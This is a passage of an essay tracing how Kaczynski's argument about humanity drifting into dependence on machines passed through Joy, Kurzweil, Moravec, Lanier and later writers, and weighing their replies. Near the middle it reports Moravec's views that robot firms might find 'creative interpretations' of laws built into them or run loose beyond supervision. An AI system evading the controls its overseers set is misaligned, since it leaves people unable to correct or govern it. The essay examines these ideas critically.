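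This is a counterexample to paragraph 121, because countries gave up germ weapons and kept microbiology. But the precedent supports less than Joy needs. The biological convention forbids states to hold germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't stop anyone from studying them, so it limits weapons and not the pursuit of knowledge. Governments also lost little money by signing, because germ weapons had no legal market. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing it. The chemical convention provides for inspections, which makes it the better model.

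Other critics doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out that people still can't agree whether cars have been good or bad for society, according to extracts in Foresight's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. If they can't judge an old invention in hindsight, he argued, they can't judge new ones in advance. This is a good objection to weighing up a whole technology before allowing it, but Joy only needs to pick out the few things that could kill nearly everyone, which is easier. For example, people could see that weaponized smallpox was a bad idea without deciding whether microbiology had done more good than harm.

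In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on future technologies. More wrote that a scientist who publishes a paper has to show that she has read the relevant work. Joy had anticipated this complaint, writing that people kept telling him his worries were old hat and asking whether that was any reason not to act on them. It is not a reason for inaction, but More's standard would still have required Joy to consult the manifesto, or at least the page of Kurzweil's book that contains paragraph 121.

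### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil himself presented the paragraph to Joy's readers. In *Promise and Peril*, published in Interactive Week on 23 October 2000, he began by agreeing with much of Joy's essay, and he objected only to its remedy. He said that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replication, that he had "played a role" in bringing them to Joy's attention, and that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible.

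Kurzweil presented the quotation much as he had presented the machine passage in his book. He introduced it with the words "One observer wrote" and revealed only afterward that the observer was Kaczynski. The wording differs slightly from the version in his book. "Progress" replaces the mistaken "programs", and Kurzweil cut the words "in favor of freedom" from Kaczynski's opening statement that industrial society cannot be reformed. Without those words, the paragraph is about technology in general and loses its political purpose.

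Kurzweil used the passage to argue about how broadly to give up technology, which he called the granularity of relinquishment. Kaczynski would give up all technology, while Joy, as Kurzweil understood him, would give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this was impossible too, because nanotechnology results from engineers in thousands of unconnected projects making things smaller. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground, leave it to terrorists and other irresponsible people, and deprive cancer patients of treatments.

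Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, so it couldn't multiply without permission. Kurzweil also listed regulation, police surveillance by computer and defensive technologies as safeguards.

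Joy and Kurzweil were closer than their argument suggested. Joy had written about "certain" technologies and kinds of knowledge, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. He never asked for an end to all nanotechnology, and the rule against machines that copy themselves in the wild was aimed at what he feared most. But he never said which technologies he would give up, and Kurzweil could fairly ask him to.

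Kurzweil wrote that Kaczynski was right about how "deeply entangled" the benefits and risks are, but then proposed to disentangle some of them. He could resolve this contradiction by saying that the entanglement is a matter of degree, and that engineers can leave out one feature of a design more easily than a government can abolish a field. That is sensible, but Kaczynski made no such exception in his paragraph, so Kurzweil would have done better not to endorse it.

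They also disagreed about defense. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, which people had predicted would destroy the networks they infected. He said the damage had come to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He admitted that computer viruses don't usually kill anyone, but argued that this strengthened his case, because people would release fewer deadly things and fight them harder. Joy had already used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that programs copying themselves out of control on a network could at worst disable a machine or take down the network, while the newer technologies risked substantial damage in the physical world.

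An average can't settle this, because one failure might be enough. Neither a ban that a single hidden laboratory can defeat nor a defense that has to work every time offers much protection. In Kurzweil's own story about Oklahoma, the authorities needed two days to find an antidote, then discovered that another germ had contaminated it and had to start again. Molly says one more day's delay would have made things far worse.

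Kurzweil's economic argument for continuing technological progress used almost the same reason Kaczynski had given in the machine passage for why people would be unable to turn off their machines. Kaczynski had written that doing so "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", and he repeated the phrase in Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) records him still saying that the technologies could not be stopped and that there was "no alternative" to the race to build defenses.

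The two kinds of suicide differ because Kaczynski's people would die without their machines, while a company that gives up a technology loses customers to a rival that hasn't. A treaty is meant to prevent that loss by having all the rivals give up the technology together. Joy saw this when he called an arms race over the new technologies "perhaps the greatest risk", but he had no answer for how to get every country to sign.

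## The Moravec passage, which Joy took from Moravec's own book

Shortly after the machine passage, Joy quoted a second long extract, in which robots leave people too poor to stay alive. He took it from *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* and called the book's material "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". But its author, the roboticist Hans Moravec, looked forward to machines succeeding human beings as the leading form of life, which he had already predicted in *Mind Children* (1988).

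### How Joy came by the book

Joy says he found *Robot* at around the time he was showing friends the Kaczynski quotation, and the dates fit. He got Kurzweil's preprint in the autumn of 1998, and by 28 November Moravec was citing pages of his new book in Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998). The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* discussed *Robot* and Kurzweil's book together, as two of three books on the same theme published within a few months, so anyone interested in one was likely to hear of the other.

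Joy could have learned Moravec's name from Kurzweil. The notes to Kurzweil's book cite *Mind Children*, and one gives a web address for computer data from a 1997 draft of a book by Moravec, but they never name *Robot*. Kurzweil didn't provide a note for every quotation, so he may have repeated some of Moravec's forecasts in his text without citing them. Joy might have picked up the general idea that machines will succeed people from such forecasts, but he needed the book or an excerpt to quote three paragraphs of *Robot*.

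Joy's essay suggests that he had read more of Moravec's book than the extract. He also quotes two short phrases that resemble sentences in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), an essay built from the same material. Moravec reworked this material for years. The abstract of his *The Universal Robot* (1991) opens almost word for word like that of the 1993 essay. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes a draft called *The Age of Mind*, due out in early 1994, that covered four generations of robots and the retirement of humanity. The 1993 essay is therefore a useful guide to what surrounded Joy's quotations in the book, though Moravec may have changed his mind in the five years between them.

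| Joy's essay | Moravec's 1993 essay | Subject in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Short Run (Early 2000s)" | "The Short Run (early 2000s)" | Robots taking over human jobs |
| "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries" | "ensuring that robot industries continue to support them" | Voters protecting their pensions |
| "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot" | "if transformed into an extensible robot" | People who replace their bodies and brains with machinery |

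Joy introduces the last of these phrases by saying how "seriously dangerous" such a human can be. He doesn't put those two words in quotation marks, but they come just before the matching part of Moravec's 1993 sentence, so he was probably following the book closely. Joy had only the Kaczynski paragraphs that Kurzweil had selected, but he chose the Moravec passage himself and could read what came before and after it.

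The 1993 essay doesn't mention marsupials, so it can't be used to check the extract. Joy's essay makes small errors in both of its quotations from Kurzweil's book, and comparing the extract with the printed *Robot* might well reveal another, possibly the odd plural "deers".

### Marsupials and markets

Moravec begins the extract by claiming that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Ten million years ago, he writes, sea separated South America from North America. The south had marsupials, mammals that mostly carry their young in a pouch, including counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. Placental mammals from the north had slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, and in his account they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

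He expects robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space. Even without being hostile to people, they would "incidentally" drive up prices until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

Moravec then says people probably have some breathing room, because no real market is completely free. Governments collect taxes, which they could use to support people "in high style" on the fruits of robot labor, "perhaps for a long while".

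The extract leaves out who owns the matter, energy and space. If robot firms bid up the price of land, landowners get richer, and at first those landowners are people. People with nothing to sell but their labor would be hurt first. Moravec had recognized this in 1993, when he wrote that something more efficient can replace workers but "owners remain unless they sell out". He also described a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, to give all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries, so that most could live on the income.

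In the earlier essay, people become poor for a different reason. Robots make goods so cheaply that prices plummet, but people have lost their jobs, and in the extreme case warehouses fill up with essentials that nobody can buy. In the extract, the necessities are too expensive. Both could happen, since cheap manufacturing doesn't create more land. A modest pension buys a lot when prices are falling, but if robot firms keep bidding for the land people live on, the pension has to grow as fast as the firms do.

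### What happened in South America

The extract oversimplifies the natural history. Many of South America's native mammals were placentals, not marsupials, including sloths, armadillos and hoofed animals that lived much as deer do elsewhere. The big pouched predators seem to have died out before the big cats arrived, in which case the cats can't have outcompeted them. The exchange of animals between the continents also took millions of years, not a few thousand.

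Some southern animals did well. Dozens of opossum species still live in South America, and one has spread as far north as Canada. Armadillos and porcupines also moved north. The northern mammals did much better overall, but the climate was changing at the same time, so their success doesn't prove that they were better competitors.

This weakens the rule Moravec starts from, since his main example fits it badly, but it doesn't refute the economic argument, which depends on prices and incomes. People are also in a very different position from the marsupials, because robots will at first need people to build them and buy what they make, while the northern mammals didn't need the marsupials for anything. Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer, made a similar point in a letter to Wired. If a virus killed everybody, he wrote, biological evolution would carry on but the "evolution" of computers would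 stop, because computers couldn't yet evolve on their own.

In the same letters pages, the journalist Gregg Easterbrook replied to Joy about genetically engineered crops. He wrote that one species sometimes bests another, but never as a runaway, because competition from something else always restores the balance. He allowed one exception: he thought human intellect might be the only runaway genetic property ever to exist. Moravec expects robots to have superior intellect, so Easterbrook's argument offers little reassurance about them.

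### A long retirement

The extract stops at taxes, on which Moravec had based a detailed plan in 1993. He suggested that the United States tax robot industries and distribute the money through social security, lowering the retirement age "towards birth" until most of the population had a pension. Robots would do the work and would not be able to vote. He called this the "comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

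The plan depended on keeping robot firms obedient. Joy reports that Moravec wanted to do this by passing laws decreeing that they be "nice", and adds a footnote listing the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In the 1993 essay, Moravec proposed building laws into the software that determines what a firm wants, so that it would have no desire to cheat. These laws might include all of corporate law. Some clauses would make law-abiding firms act together against outlaws, and others would make firms that grew too big split up. Someone who read only Joy's summary could easily think that Moravec expected robots to obey an act of Congress out of goodwill.

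Moravec told Charles Platt in a 1995 interview for Wired, extracts of which are in Elon University's collection of old predictions, that crafting these machines and the laws that control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". Wired had therefore presented Moravec's views to its readers five years before it published Joy's essay, under a headline saying he wasn't worried because "the Robots Will Love Us".

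Moravec did see ways the plan could fail. In the 1993 essay, he admitted that robot firms might find "creative interpretations" of their laws. In the Wired interview, as Elon University records it, he imagined a company going out of business and leaving its research division unsupervised in space, which would result in "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Joy could have used this against Moravec more effectively than the joke about being nice, because Moravec was describing how machines might escape the safeguards he had designed.

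Joy also mentions the danger from people who turn themselves into robots but leaves out Moravec's proposed solution. In 1993, Moravec proposed letting people improve their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their vote, their pension and their right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space.

### Did Moravec think humans would die out?

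In Joy's summary, Moravec believes that the robots "will eventually succeed us" and "that humans clearly face extinction". Moravec certainly believed that robots would succeed us. But according to Elon University, he told Platt that they would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. He also thought robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect people. The comparison with children is less reassuring than he intended, because each generation of adults does die.

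When Robot Books asked Moravec in 1998 whether people would be extinct for all practical purposes, he didn't deny it. He said robots would descend from human minds, which he thought represent people better than their cell chemistry does. He compared the change from DNA to another medium to the change from vinyl records to CDs, saying "it is the tune that matters, not the platter."

Joy's summary fairly states what Moravec expected for the human body in the long run, but it is misleading about the timing and about Moravec's attitude. Moravec expected a long and luxurious retirement first. He had called the future "paradise with plumbing", while Joy called it a "textbook dystopia". Moravec told Robot Books that producing offspring that surpass humanity would be "the grandest success possible", and that people would be "tragic failures" if they chose to stagnate.

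Joy gives his readers little sign of this. He refers once to "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", and in a passage about downloading minds he writes that robots "would in no sense be our children". This directly answers Moravec, who according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" in the book Joy was quoting. But Joy doesn't tell readers whose idea he is rejecting. Moravec was an optimist, but Max More suggested in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that Joy cited only him on runaway artificial intelligence because his view was perhaps "the most frightening available".

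Moravec's hopes depend on the robots preserving what people passed on to them, and his 1993 essay gives reasons to doubt that they would. Machines and former humans in space would keep redesigning themselves, and the laws people had built into the machines would matter less over time. He expected most of them to stay decent, because a good reputation is valuable to beings that live forever. But concern for reputation protects those who have something to trade, and people on Earth might have very little. In the same essay he predicts that an entity that falls behind its neighbors in space is "likely to be eaten", and that this may routinely happen to humans who wait too long to leave Earth.

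Even if the robots kept human values, people would disagree about whether the loss of humanity was a catastrophe, and no discovery about robots could settle that disagreement. Two of the letters in Wired took something like Moravec's side. Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at UCLA, wrote that if machines one day transcended people, "so be it", and that Joy's grandchildren, "whoever or whatever they are", would probably be happy with the result. Stephen Miller, a magazine editor, compared Joy to a dinosaur whining about not being the last word in evolution.

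### Priced out or dependent

*Joy to the World*, an article about Joy's essay, distinguishes between two dangers that Joy had put side by side. We could come to depend on robots and "essentially bore ourselves to death", or we could lose the competition for food, water and land. The distinction is right, but the first danger is a loose summary of Kaczynski, whose dependent humans don't die of boredom.

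In Kaczynski's passage, people lose control by relying on machines, until turning them off would kill them. In Moravec's extract, people could avoid relying on machines and still lose. A farmer who grew all her own food and made all her own decisions would escape the dependence Kaczynski describes, but robot firms could still outbid her for her land when the lease ran out. If the machines kept running and nobody shared the proceeds, the people in Moravec's extract would die.

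In both arguments, though, people lose their position without a robot revolt and without anyone deciding that they should. Joy may have had this in mind when he called Moravec's material supportive, and to that extent he was right.

Moravec's remedy supports Kaczynski better than the marsupial passage that Joy chose. People who lived on taxes from robot industries would escape the competition, but only by accepting the complete dependence that Kaczynski warned about. Turning off the robots would cut off their own food. Moravec also expected computers to take over policy making and law, and he predicted that robot firms trying to please their customers would learn to manipulate human minds "like adults redirecting toddlers". In The Futurist's summary of *Robot*, people may end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets. This closely matches the end of Kaczynski's third paragraph, where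 people are reduced to domestic animals.

The two men disagreed about whether such a life would be bad. Kaczynski thought people suffer when they get everything without effort. Moravec wrote that "our tribal past prepared us well for lives as idle rich". He argued that hunter-gatherers could live for several days on an afternoon's fishing or berry picking, and spent the rest of their time resting or with their children. He also pointed to Switzerland and to the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where most citizens seemed content to live on the country's wealth.

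Some of these examples do little to support Moravec's argument. Most Swiss citizens work, as he admits, so Switzerland is weak evidence about life without work. Hunter-gatherers catch their own fish, which is the kind of effort Kaczynski valued. The Gulf states are better evidence, but Moravec treats their foreign laborers as the equivalent of robots and doesn't ask how content those laborers were.

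Moravec also disagreed with Kaczynski's claim that a tiny elite would rule if people kept control of the machines. He thought that a majority with more free time, communications and democracy than people had in 1993 would refuse to let a few hereditary owners dominate them, and "would vote to change the system". He didn't explain how voters would keep their power once nobody needed their work, which was Kaczynski's reason for expecting an elite to rule.

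### Moravec's reply

Moravec had rejected the idea of stopping the machines' development before Joy proposed it. In November 1998, he told Robot Books that competition between people, companies and countries would keep machines evolving, and that stopping them had become practically impossible 10,000 years ago, when the first agricultural city-states began to compete. He thought it better for people to steer that evolution, using their "founder's position" to make sure that the machines' most basic motive was to support people. Without naming Kaczynski, he said that a war against the machines would be a war against society, and that those who fought such wars could rarely be more than "a minor nuisance".

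Moravec answered Joy in person at the Stanford symposium, just after the essay came out. According to a transcript of the symposium, he attributed the worry about new technologies largely to "a fear of change". He mentioned Kaczynski only as an example of someone who used technology to do "ridiculous things", and didn't discuss the argument about dependence or Joy's use of his book.

Most of his reply concerned terrorism and disease. He said that knowledge of how to make dynamite had spread everywhere and that society had developed ways to deal with it, much as organisms evolved immune systems. If someone released an engineered disease, it might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would work on a defense as had created it. He added that nanotechnology might cancel out biotechnology, and that people could escape both by ceasing to be biological. The comparison with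 immune systems has an obvious weakness, because organisms evolved immunity over countless generations in which many of them died, and Joy was worried about an attack that left too few survivors to learn from it.

Moravec put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", citing Joy's own observation that they needed no special materials. According to notes by Craig Kaplan, published in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Moravec wanted people to discuss the dangers and work together to avoid them. He also argued that a company with a slightly better process grows at the expense of its rivals, and recalled a 1980s slogan from American industry: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate."

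That argument weakens his own plan. If competition makes it impossible to stop building robots, it may also make it hard to tax them or impose laws on them that their rivals don't face. In 1993 he had noted that poorer countries could attract robot industries with lower taxes, and that communities that taxed too heavily would drive the firms away. He thought this would teach people to moderate their expectations. But countries might also undercut one another until the pensions were too small to live on, putting people back in the free market where he expected them to die out. His plan needs international agreement on taxes and robot law, which may be no easier to get than the agreement Joy wanted.

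Joy and Moravec were on the same program again that October, at a conference at Carnegie Mellon, though Joy appeared only in a recorded interview. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reports that Joy asked whether people wanted to make a robotic intelligence that exceeded them. Moravec traced the history of robots from a light-seeking machine of 1950 and predicted that home robots would arrive by 2010, but the article doesn't mention him replying to Joy. Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, disagreed with both men, saying society would not be willing to spend billions of dollars on robots that exceeded human abilities.

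## Who quoted the passage after Joy

Ten years after Joy's essay came out, the American publisher Feral House used his remarks on the machine passage to promote a book by Kaczynski, who wrote the passage. *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2010) collects the manifesto and some of his essays and letters. In a note at the front, Feral House mentions the three people Kaczynski killed and denies any wish to justify the crimes. It then claims that "technophiles like Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy" had expressed "their regard" for his writing, and quotes Joy as proof.

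### An altered endorsement

Feral House changed Joy's words in several places.

| Joy in Wired | Joy in the Feral House note |
|---|---|
| "Kaczynski's actions were murderous and, in my view, criminally insane." | Missing, with no mark |
| "his argument; as difficult as it is" | "his argument . . . . As difficult as it is" |
| "the reasoning in this single passage" | "the reasoning in [Kaczynski's writing]" |
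| "I felt compelled to confront it", then two paragraphs on unintended consequences | Missing, with no mark |
| "from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*" | "from Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*" |

Feral House left out the sentence in which Joy condemned the bombings. It ran together the sentence before, about his fear of being the next target, and the sentence after, which calls Kaczynski a Luddite, without marking the cut. The only dots in the quotation come after "argument", where Joy had a semicolon and nothing is missing. Readers who noticed them would reasonably assume that the publisher had marked its cuts.

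The square brackets show that someone replaced Joy's words. But editors normally use brackets to supply a name or explain a pronoun, and this replacement broadens Joy's statement. He saw merit in three paragraphs, while Feral House's version has him seeing it in Kaczynski's writing generally, which would include the call for revolution and the rest of the book. Joy could not have read the whole book in 2000, because almost a hundred pages of it are letters that Kaczynski wrote to the philosopher David Skrbina in 2004 and 2005.

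The publisher did not quote Kurzweil, though he would have been a better choice. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he tells Molly he was surprised how much of the manifesto he agreed with. That is a broader endorsement than Joy's, and the publisher could have quoted it unaltered.

Afflictor's *A Bomb Is Blown Up Only Once*, an undated blog post that plainly relies on Joy's essay, quotes Joy without alteration but makes his concession to Kaczynski broader than it was. It describes Joy as agreeing with Kaczynski's "concerns for the future of humankind". The excerpt below that description is about self-replicating robots, which the machine passage doesn't mention, so anyone who read only the post would think Kaczynski was worried about self-replication.

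### Kaczynski cites Joy

Kaczynski probably had nothing to do with the altered quotation. In an author's note of December 2009, he writes that he has no control over how the publisher promotes the book and expects to find the promotion offensive. The Swiss publisher Xenia released the first edition, *The Road to Revolution*, in 2008. It opens with a disclaimer that doesn't mention Joy, but it includes an afterword by Patrick Barriot, one of Kaczynski's correspondents, titled "Why the Future Needs Ted Kaczynski".

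Kaczynski himself cites Joy in a foreword that appears in both editions. He claims that technological progress is leading to inevitable disaster, either physical or "in terms of human dignity". To show that this is "not an eccentric opinion", he names Joy's article, which he calls famous, and books by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Richard Posner, a conservative American judge. He argues that Joy and Rees have devoted their lives to technology and would be unlikely to fear it without good reason.

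Kaczynski presents Joy as an independent witness and doesn't mention that Joy's article includes 600 words of Kaczynski's own writing. Joy had written that this passage troubled him more than anything else in Kurzweil's preprint, so Kaczynski had caused some of the alarm he cites in his support. Joy's main fear, of self-replication, owed little to Kaczynski, so the citation still has some value, but readers of the foreword can't tell how much to discount it. The appeal to expertise is weak in any case, because Kurzweil had also devoted his life to technology and was hopeful about it.

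Kaczynski describes Joy's worries more accurately than his own publisher did. He says Joy is concerned mainly with physical disaster and with machines replacing people. He refers readers to Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford on the loss of dignity. They are two of the critics Kirkpatrick Sale had criticized him for leaving out of the manifesto.

In the foreword, Kaczynski rules out relinquishment without naming it. He argues that people can decide what to do with a particular technology but can't control how technology as a whole develops, so only its collapse can prevent a greater disaster. He knows of no "conventionally published writer" who has openly said so, and he can explain their silence only as timidity. But he admits a few lines earlier that the collapse will itself be a disaster, which is a more obvious reason for writers not to recommend it.

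Kaczynski also complains that all the earlier versions of the manifesto he knew of had numerous errors, including missing parts of sentences, and that some of the errors changed the meaning of a paragraph. He says his own edition differs from the manuscript only in trivial matters such as spelling and punctuation. Kurzweil's wording of the machine passage differs from The Washington Post's in three places. If Kaczynski is right about his edition, it can help settle whether the Post or the web copies were closer to what he wrote in those places.

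### Kaczynski attacks Kurzweil

In *The techies' wet-dreams*, part of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2016) ridicules "techies" who expect a technological utopia within a few decades and count on living in it for centuries. His main example is Kurzweil. He calls their belief "Technianity" and compares it to a religion in which the Singularity, the moment when progress becomes explosive, corresponds to Judgment Day, and the techies are the elect who gain eternal life. In the main text, he mentions neither Joy nor the fact that Kurzweil had once reprinted three paragraphs of the manifesto.

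Along with the ridicule, Kaczynski gives a new version of the machine passage. He now starts from what he calls self-propagating systems, such as governments and corporations, which compete with one another to survive and grow. He argues that these systems look after people only as far as they benefit from it. They support the old and the disabled because they still need everyone else, who would resent a system that planned to discard them later. Once machines have made all people useless, there will be nobody left to placate, and systems that get rid of people will have an advantage over those that keep them.

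This version fills two gaps in the manifesto. Kaczynski wrote in 1995 that machines' decisions would bring "better results" without saying by what standard. Here the standard is the short-term survival and growth of the systems themselves, which may have little to do with what is good for people. He also drops the supposition that machines can do everything better than human beings. He argues that they need only make better technical decisions. They won't need to understand art, hold a conversation or be tactful, since these skills will be pointless if there are no humans to deal with.

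In the manifesto, the elite might control the machines and decide what became of everyone else, but in Kaczynski's later book the systems discard the elite along with the masses once they too are no longer worth their upkeep. This brings him close to Hans Moravec's free market, in which robot industries price people out of existence without any hostility, though the similarity doesn't show that he had read Moravec.

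Kaczynski also answers the proposal that people merge with their machines, which was the closest Kurzweil came to replying to him in 1999. He argues that hybrids would keep their human parts only while those parts were useful, and that competition would remove love, compassion and the desire for freedom because they would get in the way. What survived would be "totally alien" to people as they are now. Kurzweil needs a reason to think that the human part of a hybrid would remain useful. Saying that people will want to preserve it is not enough if those who don't preserve it outcompete those who do.

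The argument is weakest in its assumption about how strong competition is. Competition eliminates an expensive habit only if the expense affects who survives. If machines made a country a hundred times richer, feeding its people might be too small an expense for a rival to exploit. Kaczynski would say that small margins add up over time, but large organizations have survived for centuries despite a great deal of waste.

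His evidence that the process has begun is weak. He cites cuts to pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe, mostly from newspaper and magazine stories of 2011 to 2013. Governments were then dealing with the aftermath of a financial crisis, which explains the cuts in Greece and Spain better than automation does. He also doubted that the world's leading organizations would ever need machines with general intelligence, or would pay to develop them. Several of the largest technology companies now spend enormous sums on developing such machines. This mistake doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only machines that are good at technical decisions.

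### The first critics

People were using the quotation against Joy within days of his essay's publication. On 17 March, the technology news site The Register reported in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) that "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals" had pounced on the Kaczynski extract. It named none of them, and may only have been guessing about Sun's rivals.

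The Register defended Joy by treating the extract as a distraction. It said the extract was about human control of machines, whereas Joy's thesis concerned the risks of future technology. The contrast is odd because losing control of machines would be one of those risks, and the same article says Joy was particularly worried about robots escaping human control. Its summary of the essay is fair, since Joy spent most of his pages on self-replication. But the article in effect excused Joy for quoting Kaczynski, and it did not ask whether the passage was right.

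The Register doubted that a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all". It speculated that someone might eventually prove that a machine can't be more intelligent than its inventor, though Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997, which none of its programmers could have done.

Robert Sawyer, the science-fiction writer who had found Kurzweil's book too optimistic, ignored Kaczynski in his article in The Globe and Mail on 16 March 2000. He agreed with Joy about artificial intelligence and asked why machines smarter than people would want to be their slaves. He opposed halting genetics research because he found it "unconscionable" to tell a boy with leukemia that it would stop. He also wanted to go ahead with nanotechnology, which he thought would end poverty.

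Of the two long quotations in Joy's essay, Sawyer took up the one from Moravec, which Joy had found himself, rather than the one from Kaczynski, which Joy had found in Kurzweil's book. Sawyer reported Moravec's view that humanity's job is to build its own successors, and he favored putting on the brakes. Moravec suited his argument better because Sawyer feared machines with wills of their own, and the successors Moravec described would have them. The machines in Kaczynski's passage could be perfectly willing slaves that take control only because their owners keep asking them what to do.

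Kevin Kilty, as described earlier, answered the passage premise by premise, although he thought the premises were Joy's. Someone who never mentioned the passage gave the best answer to it from this period.

### Lanier and Kurzweil

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the belief that computers are about to become "ultra-intelligent masters" of matter and life. He summarized two fears from Joy's essay, that robots would brush humanity aside and that a madman would engineer an epidemic. He traced the first fear to "Ray Kurzweil and others", and his essay doesn't name Kaczynski.

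Lanier's main objection was that software is bad. Processors were getting faster at an exponential rate, but programs remained brittle and bloated, and the problems they had to handle kept growing. Ten years earlier, indexing the files on his laptop had taken about an hour. On his new laptop, which was far faster, the job took all night, because it held much more data and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. If software stayed this bad while computers multiplied, he argued, looking after them would eventually occupy nearly everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". The manifesto passage had described the masses as superfluous, but in Lanier's future their work would be needed. His prediction has not held up well, because AI systems now write and repair a good deal of software.

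Another of his arguments, which directly concerns the drift into dependence, has lasted better. Lanier wrote that people make themselves stupid so that software will seem smart. He pointed out that Americans were borrowing money they didn't need in order to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them. Americans went on trusting the ratings through a wave of personal bankruptcies.

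In Kaczynski's story, people hand over decisions because machines make better ones, but Lanier's borrowers had handed over a decision to a machine that made poor ones. A bank may use a crude score because it is cheap or because every other bank uses it, and customers then have to live by it. If that is how dependence begins, it can begin without intelligent machines or better results. But a bad program is also easier to give up than a good one, and switching off a credit score would not amount to suicide, as Kaczynski said turning off the machines eventually might.

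Lanier concluded that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." He believed that particular people will be responsible for whatever happens. This principle is useful when a company blames its computer for refusing a loan. It is harder to apply to the drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski described, which consists of many decisions that are each sensible. A hospital manager who lets a program schedule the nurses isn't abdicating responsibility, and neither is the next manager, who lets it order supplies.

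Lanier himself feared inequality. He thought that if the rich could buy near immortality and improved children, they might become a different species from everyone else. Joy had mentioned the same worry in one sentence. The worry also resembles Kaczynski's paragraph on the elite, though Lanier's rich don't need to control machines to separate themselves from everyone else.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied at length to Lanier. He mentioned Joy once, remarking that it wasn't always clear whether Joy's "manifesto" had another half, and didn't mention Kaczynski. But in defending software, he listed tasks that people already trusted to it, including landing aircraft, monitoring patients in intensive care, making medical diagnoses and choosing investments. He knew of no crash caused by automated landing software, and added that "the same, however, cannot be said for human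 reliability."

Two years after reprinting Kaczynski's argument for why people let machines decide, Kurzweil made the same argument with real examples. He meant it as good news, which it was for airline passengers. He closed by agreeing with Lanier that humanity's destiny is in its own hands, but he counted technology as part of "our hands". By that definition, people can't lose control to their machines, whatever the machines decide. This settles the matter too easily, since someone whose loan a computer has refused won't feel that he made the decision himself.

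### A quiz with the author's name removed

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, later replaced "machines" with "AI" in the machine passage and asked his readers to guess who had written it. The Roots of Progress' *Quote quiz answer* gives the author's name and a longer extract in the original words.

This was a cleaner test than Joy's in one respect, because Crawford's readers didn't find the passage in another author's book, as Joy had. But they read an altered version. "AI" makes the passage sound like a comment on current events and narrows its meaning, because Kaczynski was writing about whole systems of machines. The change also removed a clue to the passage's age, which was the point of the quiz.

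Crawford cites a 2009 essay on the Unabomber by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, as his source for the passage. His longer extract follows the Post in all three places where Kurzweil's book differs from the newspaper, so it did not come from Kurzweil or Joy. He may have taken it from Kelly or from an accurate copy of the manifesto. The extract ends at the word "suicide", so it omits the paragraph on the elite.

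Crawford says that people should judge ideas apart from whoever held them, and that he doesn't want to discredit the argument by linking it to a terrorist. He is interested in the idea's history. Someone had it in the 1990s, before modern neural networks, and he notes that a version existed long before computers, which he thinks shows what sort of evidence a person needs to arrive at it. An argument that doesn't depend on the details of any machine might be sound for many kinds of machine, or it might be something people will believe whatever the machines are like.

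He then turns to Kaczynski after all, quoting Kelly's rebuttal at length and endorsing it with an "Amen". Kelly argues that technology gives people more freedom than it takes away, and that this is why billions of them leave mountain shacks for cities. Kelly describes Kaczynski's shack as small, smoky and full of things bought from shops, and suggests that his prison cell was an improvement.

This is a good reply to the manifesto's claim that technology destroys freedom, but it doesn't answer the quoted passage. The drift Kaczynski describes there depends on people preferring what technology offers at each step, and the migrants in Kelly's example are doing what the argument predicts. Kelly would have to show that they could still change their minds after a few generations in the city, and the condition of Kaczynski's cabin has no bearing on that. The reply Crawford's readers got was largely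 about Kaczynski, although they had been asked to consider the argument without its author.

In his attack on the techies, Kaczynski calls Kelly's writing "so vague as to border on the meaningless".

### The argument without the quotation

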